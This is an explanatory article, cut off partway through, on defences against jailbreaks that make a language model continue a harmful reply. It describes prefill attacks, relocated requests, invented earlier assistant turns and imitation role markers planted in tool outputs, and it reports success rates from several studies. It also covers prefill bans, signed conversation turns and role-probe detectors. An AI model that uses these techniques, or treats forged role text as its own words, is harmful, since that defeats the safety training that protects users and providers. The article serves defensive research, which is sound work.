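# Defences against jailbreaks that make a language model continue a harmful reply

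## What a continuation attack is

Companies that build chat products train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is any technique that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and in a continuation attack, the attacker places cooperative-sounding text where the model treats it as the start of its own reply. The model then tends to continue the answer instead of deciding whether to refuse. The attacker doesn't have to disguise the request or argue for it, though the model would usually refuse the same request if it were sent in the ordinary way.

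Researchers and AI companies have proposed defences that include rules about who may write in the reply, classifiers that look for text under the wrong speaker's name, extra training in backing out of a harmful answer, checks that run while the model writes, and adjustments to the model's internal activity. All of them depend on the fact that a chat model receives a conversation as one long string, though the chat window hides this.

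### What the model receives

That string is made up of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers first train a model on this task, called next-token prediction, using a very large amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may extend the pattern with "What is the capital of Germany?" Further training on conversations produces a model that answers "Paris". According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, models trained to chat still continue a sequence of tokens, just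 as base models do.

A chat template joins the messages in a conversation, each with a role and some content, into one token sequence with the roles marked. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user (the person typing) and assistant (the model).

Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, *Using the Messages API*, includes a harmless question: what is Latin for ant, (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera or (C) Formicidae? In a format common among open models, the model would receive this as one sequence: a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a line break, the question with its three options, a marker that closes the message, another opening marker, the word "assistant", and a line break. The sequence ends there, so the next token the model produces is the first token of the answer.

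The assistant header is the set of tokens that marks the start of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the tokens that bridge the user's prompt and the assistant's response. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some formats have no separate header. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, the marker that closes the user's instruction serves the same purpose.

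The markers are special tokens, which the template can insert but ordinary text cannot produce. If a user types the characters of a marker, the software that cuts text into tokens breaks them into several ordinary tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is for security, because anyone who could type a working marker could forge a message from somebody else, much as attackers once typed database commands into web forms. In principle, the role named after the last special token before a passage identifies its source, but models do not reliably follow that rule.

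### Prefills and what resembles them

A prefill is the start of a reply, written by someone other than the model, which the model then continues. Prefills have legitimate uses. In Anthropic's example, the developer starts the reply to a question about ants with "The answer is (", and Claude Opus 4.5 returns the single letter C. Hugging Face's example starts the reply with the opening of a JSON record, a standard data format, so that the model fills in the rest. In DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the prefill opens a block of Python code, which forces the model to write Python.

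Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, a paper that proposes one of the newer defences, set out the attack version formally. In slightly simpler notation, write x for the request together with its template tokens, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, and P for the probabilities that the model assigns. Normally the model samples every reply token in turn:

yₜ ~ P( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

With a prefill of length k, somebody fixes the first k reply tokens as ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, and free generation starts only after them:

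yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The difficulty is that a prefill, which is text an attacker places at the start of the model's reply, has the same form as text the model wrote. The model conditions on tokens, and tokens carry no label showing whether the model sampled them or someone else typed them. A prefill can be a few words long, or it can be deep, running to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, and at that length the attacker has already supplied much of the harmful answer.

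The formula helps to separate prefills from two techniques that resemble them. Let o be a cooperative opening and c the harmful content that would follow it. By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities,

P(o, c | x) = P(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

For a harmful request, a well-trained model makes P(o | x) tiny. A user can try to raise it by asking the model to begin its answer with "Certainly", but the model still samples every token and can still open with a refusal. Anthropic similarly warns developers who want to control the format of harmless responses that an instruction in the system prompt, unlike a prefill, doesn't guarantee how the response starts.

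A more serious attempt uses an optimised suffix. The attacker searches for a string that, when appended to the request, makes a cooperative opening as likely as possible. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that such searches usually target the opening because it is easy to optimise. They also note that an attacker can skip the search and draw many replies at varied sampling settings until one starts without a refusal.

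A prefill sets P(o | x) to 1. The attack then depends on P(c | x, o), the chance that the model continues after the opening. In many models this chance is high because of shallow alignment, meaning that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. A defence that lowers P(c | x, o) should therefore also help against optimised suffixes and harmful openings sampled by chance, which a ban on prefills does not stop.

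### The relocated request

An attacker may only need to move words that are already in the prompt. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a short suffix that invites continuation to harmful requests and tested it in two positions. The models usually refused when the suffix was inside the user's turn, but complied much more often when it came just after the end of that turn, where a model reads it as the start of its own reply. This is a relocated request, in which part of the request moves from the user's turn to the model's. In the notation above, it is a prefill whose k tokens come from the user's message. A harmless equivalent would be to move "The answer is (" from the end of the ant question to the start of the answer.

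Because the wording stays constant, the comparison isolates the effect of position, unlike an ordinary prefill experiment. Deng and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful content. They used AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, and JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain 100 instructions each. With relocated requests, the ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 16% on AdvBench, 26% on JailbreakBench and 58% on MaliciousInstruct. The ASR for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was higher, at 36% on JailbreakBench and 68% on MaliciousInstruct.

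On AdvBench, the attack on the Llama model failed for about five requests in six. Both models are small and, by the end of 2026, old, so the exact rates are not a reliable guide to current systems. The contrast between the two positions is the more useful finding. Deng and colleagues trace it to competition between components of the model (attention heads), some of which favour continuing and others refusing.

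### What the attacker controls

Whether anyone can put text past that boundary depends on who runs the model, and so does the choice of defences.

An attacker can control everything about how an open-weight model runs. The developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, build the token sequence by hand and write any opening after the header. An interface rule can't prevent this. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and found the weakness in all of them. They also note that a local user can switch off the input and output filters that protect a hosted model. The user can also switch off a check during generation, or any adjustment of internal activity that runs as separate code.

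Only the defences that the developer has trained into the weights remain, and the attacker can remove even those by training the model further. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. A defence built into the weights can therefore stop an attacker who only writes prefills, but it may fail against one who retrains the model.

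An attacker who can only reach the model through an API, the interface through which a developer's program sends messages to a hosted model, can start the model's reply only if the service allows it. The caller submits a list of messages with roles, and if the last one has the assistant role, some services treat it as the start of the reply, called a prefill. Anthropic accepts a prefill for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for all others, while Huawei Cloud's documentation, updated in August 2026, still describes how to supply one. A caller can also invent a whole past reply by Claude, but a new user message then follows it, and the model begins its next reply from an empty start.

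Here the provider keeps the weights and the surrounding software, so it can use every kind of defence: refusing the prefill, scanning it with a classifier, checking the reply as it grows, training the model, or changing its internal signals at run time. But a developer may have built and tested a defence against a different attack. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, treats control over the start of the reply as a different threat model from the prompt-based jailbreaks in its main study, and tests it separately. A good score against hostile prompts is no evidence that a defence works against prefills, which need their own test.

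The weakest attacker can only write text that imitates role markers, either in a user's message or in a web page or email that the model opens while working as an agent. The attacker cannot insert real special tokens, and the template still adds a genuine assistant header after the text, so the model's reply starts out empty. The attack works only if the model attributes the text to the wrong role.

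Counterfeit markers fool current models. Edelman and colleagues planted forged user messages, with typed imitations of the markers, in the output of tools that a model was using. In their own test environment, the models carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. Because the forgeries were user messages about everyday tasks such as calendars and email, the experiment doesn't measure how often a counterfeit assistant reply would extract harmful content.

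A ban on prefills does not stop this attacker, who never uses the reply field. The provider can instead filter or escape strings that look like markers, or run a detector for text under the wrong role. It can also still train the model against the attack and check its replies. An attacker who is only a customer of a hosted service cannot switch off any of these defences.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

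ASR depends on the judge, usually another language model, and on what the experimenters give it to read. Deng and colleagues let the model write only 32 tokens and had a judge based on GPT-4 label each response a success or a failure, counting deflections and harmless alternatives as failures. If a reply started to comply and backed out after those 32 tokens, the judge would not see the change. Struppek and colleagues allow up to 4,096 tokens and count a response as harmful only if two separate judging models both rate it as strong help. In one of their measures, however, they give the attacker 115 attempts per request and count the request as broken if any attempt succeeds. This measure is stricter about each reply but allows far more tries, which suits a patient attacker running a model at home. Because of these differences, percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

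ASR also needs a baseline, which is the rate of harmful replies without an attack. Qi and colleagues call this the "harmfulness rate" and use ASR only for results under attack. On their set of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Gemma-7B had a harmfulness rate of 2.1%, so an attack with an ASR of 2% would not have made that model more harmful.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses, and it isn't quite the same as one minus the ASR. Zhang and colleagues measure it by searching the 50 tokens after a prefill for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or, when the defence is an external classifier, by counting its decisions to block. A model can avoid giving harmful help without using any such phrase. In some of the replies that Deng and colleagues print, the model continues the supplied opening from mid-sentence and turns it into a warning about ethics. A judge of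 harmfulness would record a failed attack there, but a keyword search might record no refusal.

One drawback of a defence is over-refusal, since a model that has learned to be careful may refuse harmless requests that merely sound bad. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures it with harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, 962 from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A classifier sorts the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and both kinds of refusal count towards the rate.

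How often a model refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on which prompts are used. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B-IT, with no added defence, refused none of the mathematics problems in two benchmarks but 14% of the XSTest prompts. So if a model with a defence refuses 14% of XSTest prompts, the defence may not have added any refusals, and a model refusing no school mathematics problems is only weak evidence that its defence leaves harmless prompts unaffected.

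## Interface rules on who may write the reply

A company that hosts a model also runs the software that assembles each prompt, so it can decide who may write in which role. These rules are based on where text came from, so a server can enforce them without judging whether the text is harmful. A rule against supplying the start of the model's reply blocks "The answer is (" as well as the first line of a weapons recipe. It doesn't make the model refuse more harmless questions, but it takes features away from developers.

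### Rejecting a supplied opening

Under the simplest rule, the server checks only the role of the last message. If that role is the assistant's, the server returns an error without running the model.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the company's version of the rule to 5 February 2026, the day it launched Claude Opus 4.6. One reason, according to the migration advice in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 safety report, *System Card* (2026), adds that prefilling an incomplete reply "was a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". That sentence directly follows the statement that prefilling was removed, but Anthropic does not say misuse was the reason.

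The rule does not change P(c | x, o), in the notation used earlier, so the model itself can still continue a prefill. Anthropic's automated auditor, a model that probes Claude for bad behaviour before release, could still prefill incomplete replies for Opus 4.6 to continue. Anthropic tells the model scoring these tests that behaviour after such a prefill presents no opportunity for real-world misuse.

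OpenAI has been blunter about its motive. When a developer asked for prefills on the company's forum, an engineer replied that the feature is so effective that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes the reply in an April 2026 article that also reports tests of 11 models from four providers. The table combines Do's findings with Anthropic's documentation.

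| Service | Models | If the last message is the assistant's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Claude 4.5 and earlier | Accepts it |
| Anthropic API | Claude 4.6 and later | Returns an error |
| OpenAI API | GPT models | Rejects it, according to the forum reply |
| Microsoft Azure, through a proxy | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Accepts it |
| Amazon Bedrock | DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | Returns an error |
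| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet | Accepts it |
| Google Vertex AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | Returns an error |
| Self-hosted servers (Ollama, vLLM, TGI) | Any open-weight model | Accepts it by default |

Whether Bedrock accepts prefills probably depends on the model, as it does with Google. Do's conclusion that Bedrock blocks all prefills goes too far, since VPNCentral's news article *Single line of code can jailbreak 11 AI models* points to Amazon documentation that describes prefilling for Claude on Bedrock. Do's result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, doesn't settle how Google treats its successors.

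Among the models that accepted the extra message, Do's attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 420 attempts per model. The rate was zero for the three models where the message was blocked. The requests were for malicious code and hidden system prompts, and Do gives no rates for them without a prefill, so it's hard to tell how much the prefill raised the success rates.

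Even when an interface accepts the message, the model may not continue it. Do reports one exchange in which the supplied text opens a JSON record with one field name, and GPT-4o answers with a complete new record under a different field name. This looks like a new reply after a finished message. If so, the Azure results may not concern prefills in the strict sense.

The rule also broke some legitimate software. In a post on Google's developer forum headed *Bug*, a user of the coding tool Antigravity described Claude sessions that ran normally for several turns and then failed, and suspected that the tool had left an assistant message at the end of the history. A June 2026 complaint on the same forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quotes the error "The conversation must end with a user message." The release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*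 (2026) describes a fix in Agno, a library for building agents. Agno now adds a user message whenever the history would otherwise end with an assistant message, so that Claude begins a new reply.

### What developers used prefills for

An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling. Starting the reply with an opening brace made Claude skip its introduction and go straight to a JSON object. A role name in square brackets helped it stay in character during a long role-play. Even then, Anthropic noted that prefills did not work with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

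Structured outputs replace the opening brace. The developer submits a schema, a formal description of the reply's required fields and the type of value each takes, and the service guarantees a reply that fits. Anthropic's release notes mention compiling a grammar, which suggests the usual technique: software turns the schema into rules about which tokens may come next and blocks the rest at every step. In one of Anthropic's prefill examples, Claude turns a product description into a record with a name, size, price and list of colours. The brace made such a record likely, but a schema also ensures that every field appears, so it serves this purpose better.

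Structured outputs left their test phase on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 was released without support for prefills. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs on the Fable models and must rely on a written instruction instead.

For the other uses of prefill, developers mostly have to rely on written instructions. Anthropic suggests that developers avoid preambles by asking for a direct answer in the system prompt and deleting any introduction that still appears. To resume an interrupted reply, the developer quotes its last words in a user message and asks Claude to continue. Reminders that developers once put in a prefill, such as those that kept a persona consistent, can go in the user's turn or come from a tool. Claude will usually comply, but these methods lack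 the guarantee that a prefill gave.

Some developers had also used prefills to get past unnecessary refusals, and Anthropic tells them that clear prompting should now be enough. This use works the same way as the attack, so a rule that ignores content can't ban the attack without also banning this use.

Developers have since lost another way to fix how a reply begins. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 reject requests that force the model to call a particular tool. Developers can still require any tool call to match a schema, but they have to ask for the call in the prompt. Anthropic doesn't connect this change with jailbreaks.

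### Keeping special tokens out of user text

A ban on final assistant messages works only if the server sets where each message ends. In Anthropic's first interface, the developer did this. Anthropic's migration guide shows that developers sent a single string with the speakers' labels typed into it, ending with the assistant's label. Any text after that label was a prefill, and there was no separate message for a rule to reject. The current interface takes a list of messages, and the server marks where each one begins and ends.

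A vulnerability remains if the server inserts the user's text into the chat template before tokenizing it, because a marker the user typed may then become a real one. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes how someone with only a chat window can use this to insert invented turns and gain much of what a prefill offers. The remedy is to tokenize each user message with special tokens disabled and add the real markers afterwards. Ordinary users would not notice the change. Text that only resembles a marker may still fool the model, and the next section covers role detectors for that problem.

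### Storing or signing past turns

Even with both rules in place, a caller can submit earlier assistant messages that the model never wrote. Most model interfaces are stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing between requests and the client sends the whole conversation each time.

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) invented an earlier reply in which the assistant discussed a forbidden subject and offered to say more, then had the user accept. They tried this on 18 models with 11 tasks, allowed five attempts at each, and checked the outputs by hand. The attack worked on most of the models for most tasks, but failed on every task with two Llama-2 models. The test favours the attacker, and the tasks include a profane rant about inflation, which some models might have written without the attack.

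Claude Opus 4.6 is also vulnerable to invented turns, though Anthropic reports that it is less vulnerable than other models and slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's ban on prefilling incomplete replies removed what the company describes as the more powerful technique.

One of the two remedies Russinovich and Salem propose is for the server to store the conversation, so that the client sends only the new message and cannot rewrite earlier ones. They warn that keeping every user's history would be expensive. It would also be a problem for customers whose contracts forbid the provider to retain their data.

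Signatures avoid the storage. Write h for the conversation so far, r for the model's reply and K for a secret key that only the provider holds. The server returns the reply together with

s = Sign(K, h, r)

and the client sends all three back with its next message. The server checks s against h and r and rejects the request if somebody has altered either. The signature has to cover h as well as r. Otherwise an attacker could take a genuine "Yes, I can help with that" from a conversation about gardening and place it under a different question.

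A valid signature proves only that the model wrote the reply. If an attacker obtains a harmful reply through another jailbreak, that reply will still have a valid signature in the next turn. Strict checking would also block developers who write sample replies for the model to imitate, or who import conversations from another company's model.

An attacker can also put the invented dialogue inside an ordinary user message, where the interface has no separate turns to verify. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compared this flattened version with separate turns, keeping the content the same. Separate turns worked better, but the flattened version still succeeded 73.5% of the time on the looser of two scoring thresholds and 29.0% on the stricter, far above a direct request. Much of the attack's strength evidently comes from what the text says, which rules about provenance don't address.

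### Binding a thinking block to its context

Anthropic runs a check much like the signature scheme, for a different purpose. Recent Claude models reason before they answer, and the API returns that reasoning encrypted in a thinking block. The client sends the block back with the next message so that Claude can build on it. Since 1 September 2026, beginning with Claude Fable 5.1, the API has checked that the context before a returned block is the same as when Claude produced it. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* says that the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message must stay unchanged. If anything differs, the API either returns an error or drops the block and lets Claude answer without that reasoning.

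The check's stated purpose is to hinder illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it applies to accounts created from 31 August 2026.

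This rule would be a weak defence against jailbreaks, because it protects only the history before a thinking block, and an invented reply doesn't need a thinking block. The developer guide explains how to add a turn written by another provider's model as plain text. If the developer lets the API drop mismatched blocks, the edited history still reaches Claude.

It is more useful as evidence of the problems verification can cause. Software that summarises old turns to save space, inserts reminders or changes tools partway through a conversation may need rewriting. Anthropic's server can now write and sign a summary, which the client sends in place of the original turns. Signature checks can also reject legitimate requests. *Elevated errors* (2026), an Anthropic incident report from January that predates the context check, describes thinking blocks whose signatures the service rejected as invalid.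 Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between its own API, Bedrock and Vertex AI until engineers had fixed the fault.

### Models that anyone can run

None of these rules restricts a person who runs open weights. A company that serves an open model to customers can add the message-order check itself. Do recommends this because the common server programs don't apply one by default.

None of Do's 420 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on Bedrock, but its rule kept the attack from reaching the model, so the result doesn't measure Llama's own resistance. *Sockpuppetting*, a paper on prefill attacks, tested the same model without such a rule and reports a 90% success rate when three simple openings are each tried, along with 22% on Gemma-7B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so the difference between their results on Llama doesn't measure the rule's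 effect.

Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into open models, so that the model rejects a conversation history without a valid signature. This seems unlikely to work. A person who runs the model at home also generates its replies there, so the signing key would have to be on the same machine, and further training could teach the model to ignore the check.

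## Detecting text placed under the wrong role

The server that assembles a prompt records the true role of each passage, but the model has to infer the role from the tokens, sometimes wrongly. This perceived role affects how the model uses the passage. A classifier that compares the true and perceived roles can flag a mismatch before the model writes anything.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls such a mismatch role confusion. Most research on it concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent opens. The model receives the text as tool output, which it should treat only as information, but it follows the instructions as though the user had sent them. In a continuation attack, the model instead mistakes the planted text for its own words. Researchers have studied these attacks much less,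 so most of the evidence below applies to them only by inference.

### How a model infers the speaker

Ye and colleagues measure perceived roles with role probes. These estimate which speaker the model takes a token to come from. A role probe is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces as it processes the token. To train the probe, they wrapped passages from the web, unchanged, in the markers of each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's reply. Since the markers were the only difference, the probe could learn nothing but their effect on the activations. Real conversations make poor training data for this because text under the user's marker usually also sounds like a user.

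They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Under the correct markers, the passages of reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user markers. In four open models, text in the style of a user scored 76% to 88% for the user role even under a tool marker. Style had a stronger effect than the markers, which favours attackers because they can imitate a style but can't write a real marker.

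The experiment most similar to a continuation attack added invented reasoning, written in the target model's style, after a harmful request in the user's message. Six OpenAI models complied with 60% of these requests on average, but almost never complied with the same requests without the added reasoning. An absurd justification worked nearly as well as a plausible one (60% against 63%), while rephrasing the same argument in a different style cut the rate from 61% to 10%. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose with the probe's score for the reasoning role, from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. The score predicts the outcome before the reply begins, but rephrasing may change more than the perceived role, so the experiment doesn't establish what causes each success.

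Edelman and colleagues distinguish content cues, such as style, from structure cues, which are the markers and formatting around a message. To test them separately, they quoted a snippet from a conversation and asked the model whether it came from a tool. In one version they merged several real messages into one, so that some of the wording suggested the wrong speaker but no marker did. In the other they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and added imitation markers. Misleading wording hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to the wording. The results change with the phrasing of the question, so they allow only a rough comparison of the models.

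An attacker can supply both cues at once. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, planted instructions in the tool outputs of AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated banking, travel and messaging tasks. Adding imitation role markers to these instructions raised the attack's average success rate across six models from 5.18% to 32.05%. Markers copied from one model's template often worked on another model, and altered versions that would get past a rule-based filter also worked.

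Escaping special characters is also unreliable. Edelman and colleagues tested their attack in AgentDojo with JSON tool outputs and the attack's quotation marks and line breaks escaped. Claude Opus 5 still carried out the planted task 83.6% as often as when the user asked for it directly. Filtering suspicious strings alone will therefore miss some forgeries, which is a reason to examine the model's activations as well.

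### Why training against one forgery misses another

Edelman and colleagues show that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to follow the reliable rule of reading the role named after the last real special token. They also show that a two-layer transformer with different weights can follow unreliable rules.

One of these rules uses content alone. For each word x, the network computes

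ℓ(x) = log [ P(x | user) / P(x | tool) ]

which is positive for words that users write more often than tools do. It averages ℓ over the nearby words and answers "user" if the result is above zero. An attacker defeats this rule by writing like a user.

To use structure, the network gives every position j a score and reads the role at the highest-scoring position:

score(j) = κ·j + β·[ n(j) + real(j) + η·fake(j) ]

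Here n(j) is 1 if the token names the user or tool role, and real(j) and fake(j) record whether a real or an imitation marker comes just before it. The constant κ gives more weight to recent positions, and β gives more weight to role names that follow markers. If η is 0, the network ignores imitation markers, and if η is 1, it treats them as real. In a conversation without imitation markers, fake(j) is zero throughout, so both settings give the same answers. Training on such conversations therefore doesn't favour the safe setting, η = 0.

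Edelman and colleagues then trained small two-layer models to see which rule they would learn. In the artificial conversations, the words in user and tool messages came from different distributions, and the correct reply depended on whether the previous message came from the user or a tool. They trained the models first on text that mostly had no role markers, with imitation markers in a tenth of it, and then on conversations with real markers. After this, misleading content fooled the models, but imitation markers alone did not. A final stage of training swapped the content of some user and tool messages while keeping the correct replies. The models learned to resist misleading content, but imitation markers now fooled them. Attacks that combined misleading content with imitation markers worked before this stage and only slightly less well after it. The models' attention had shifted from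 content words to role names, but they still did not distinguish real markers from imitations.

The same thing happened in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. Edelman and colleagues trained one version against misleading content and another against imitation markers, then asked each version who had sent a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on forgeries that neither version had seen in training.

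| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Other imitation markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

A developer could train a model against both kinds of forgery together, but Edelman and colleagues warn that more sophisticated forgeries might still work. They propose a detector instead.

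### Role probes as detectors

The simplest detection method is to ask the model who sent a passage. Edelman and colleagues tried this on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, with 1,000 conversations per condition. Both models attributed every forged passage to the wrong source, which exposed the forgery, and made no errors on clean tool outputs. When the researchers added an instruction to the planted text to attribute everything to the tool, detection fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen. Asking about every passage also takes a lot of extra computation.

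A role probe is cheaper because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on conversations with real markers and a plausible order of turns, but filled the messages with random tokens. The probe learned to separate tool messages from everything else, and the wording could not help it. To check a tool message m, the detector takes the highest score of any token in it:

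s(m) = max over tokens t in m of P(not tool | hₜ)

where hₜ stands for the activations at token t. If s(m) exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the message. Using the maximum stops an attacker from diluting a forged passage with harmless text.

For both models, the probe caught more than 99% of attacks without flagging any harmless messages, a false positive rate of 0%. Over the range of false positive rates from 0% to 1%, it outperformed probes trained on realistic injections, including injections with imitation markers. It also beat the best of more than 100 probes built with Ye and colleagues' method, which uses single messages rather than conversations. The probe worked even on forgeries that relied on content alone, probably because, as Ye and colleagues found, style and markers have similar effects on the activations.

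These results are excellent, but the test was favourable to the probe. Edelman and colleagues counted only attacks that fooled the model at least once in eight runs. That is reasonable for a security tool, but it leaves out attacks that the model resisted, which may be harder to detect. The probe raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 700. The attacks were also designed to fool the model rather than the probe.

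All the attacks in this test were tool outputs posing as a user, so we can only infer that the probe would work against continuation attacks. It seems most likely to work on a web page that contains a fake assistant reply, since it was trained to classify both user and assistant text as "not tool". For the same reason, it can't detect a user's message that imitates an assistant reply. That would take a new probe trained to separate those two roles.

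Comparing a text's marked role with its perceived role is less suited to detecting prefills. A prefill follows an assistant header, so the two roles can agree, leaving no mismatch to flag. The server may know that a caller supplied the text, but checking the order of messages is a simpler way to find that out. A user's request moved into the assistant's turn might be easier to detect, because it is still worded as a user's message. Edelman and colleagues did not test this.

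### What else a probe may learn

A probe can score well without detecting what its designers intended. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that flag injected instructions in AgentDojo's tool outputs in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. The usual training data takes its harmless examples from other points in the attacked conversations, so attacks and harmless examples also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

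Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier from seven numbers describing the stage of the conversation and the lengths of its texts. It used neither the words nor the activations, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless example, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The usual probes scored only slightly higher on the same test, at 0.97 to 1.00.

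To expose the shortcuts, the researchers compared each attack with a clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also built look-alikes, in which a harmless notice replaces the attacker's request inside the same formatted block. At the default threshold, the usual probe flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes across six open models. It was reacting largely to the stage of the conversation and the formatting.

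Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data, and using a slightly different classifier, cut these rates to 17% and 11%. The new probe still caught 96% of attacks without special formatting. It was less reliable in applications absent from its training data, where it flagged only 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes but caught just 58% of unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the usual probe. This gap depends partly on the threshold. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the two probes caught 82% and 80% of the attacks that had succeeded.

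False alarms matter because a provider may send every flagged output to a slower check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, at the default threshold, the usual probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs in familiar applications to that check, while the new probe would send 74,000. If each check takes one second, that is about 88 hours of checking with the usual probe and 21 hours with the new one.

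Training a probe on random tokens, as Edelman and colleagues did, prevents it from relying on the usual wording of attacks. Their clean examples came from ordinary tool use, so the probe's false alarm rate on harmless text that resembles a counterfeit reply is still unknown. There is plenty of such text. Software documentation includes sample chats with their role markers, and users paste old conversations into a message to ask for a summary. A provider should train and test a probe on these cases before letting it block anything.

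A separate test of role probes gave weaker results. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted Ye and colleagues' method to measure how closely injected text resembles a system message. In a test with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout, the measure distinguished attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.707 for a Qwen model and 0.770 for a Gemma model. Attacks that the model obeyed were easier to detect (0.822 for Qwen and 0.802 for Gemma) than attacks it ignored (0.631 and 0.757).

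This doesn't contradict Edelman and colleagues, who used a different kind of probe, kept only attacks that had worked at least once, and looked only for forged roles. Many injections give the model an order without forging a role, so a role probe is unlikely to react to them. Gupta and Tembey found that another detector, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, was better at spotting successful attacks, with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma.

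### Whether a model recognises an inserted reply

A developer might hope that the model itself, rather than an attached detector, recognises text it didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as between independent and blockbuster games. They avoided harmful topics because a model may reject a harmful passage for its content without recognising that someone else wrote it. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that the model always answered the same way, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

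The researchers then placed text arguing for the other option in a block of reasoning, in roughly the first 25 words of the reply, or in a complete earlier reply. The opening words are an ordinary prefill, cut off mid-sentence. Afterwards they asked the model whether somebody else had written any of its earlier text, and counted a correct "not me" answer as detection. They also recorded resistance, meaning that the model's final answer differed from the position the inserted text argued for.

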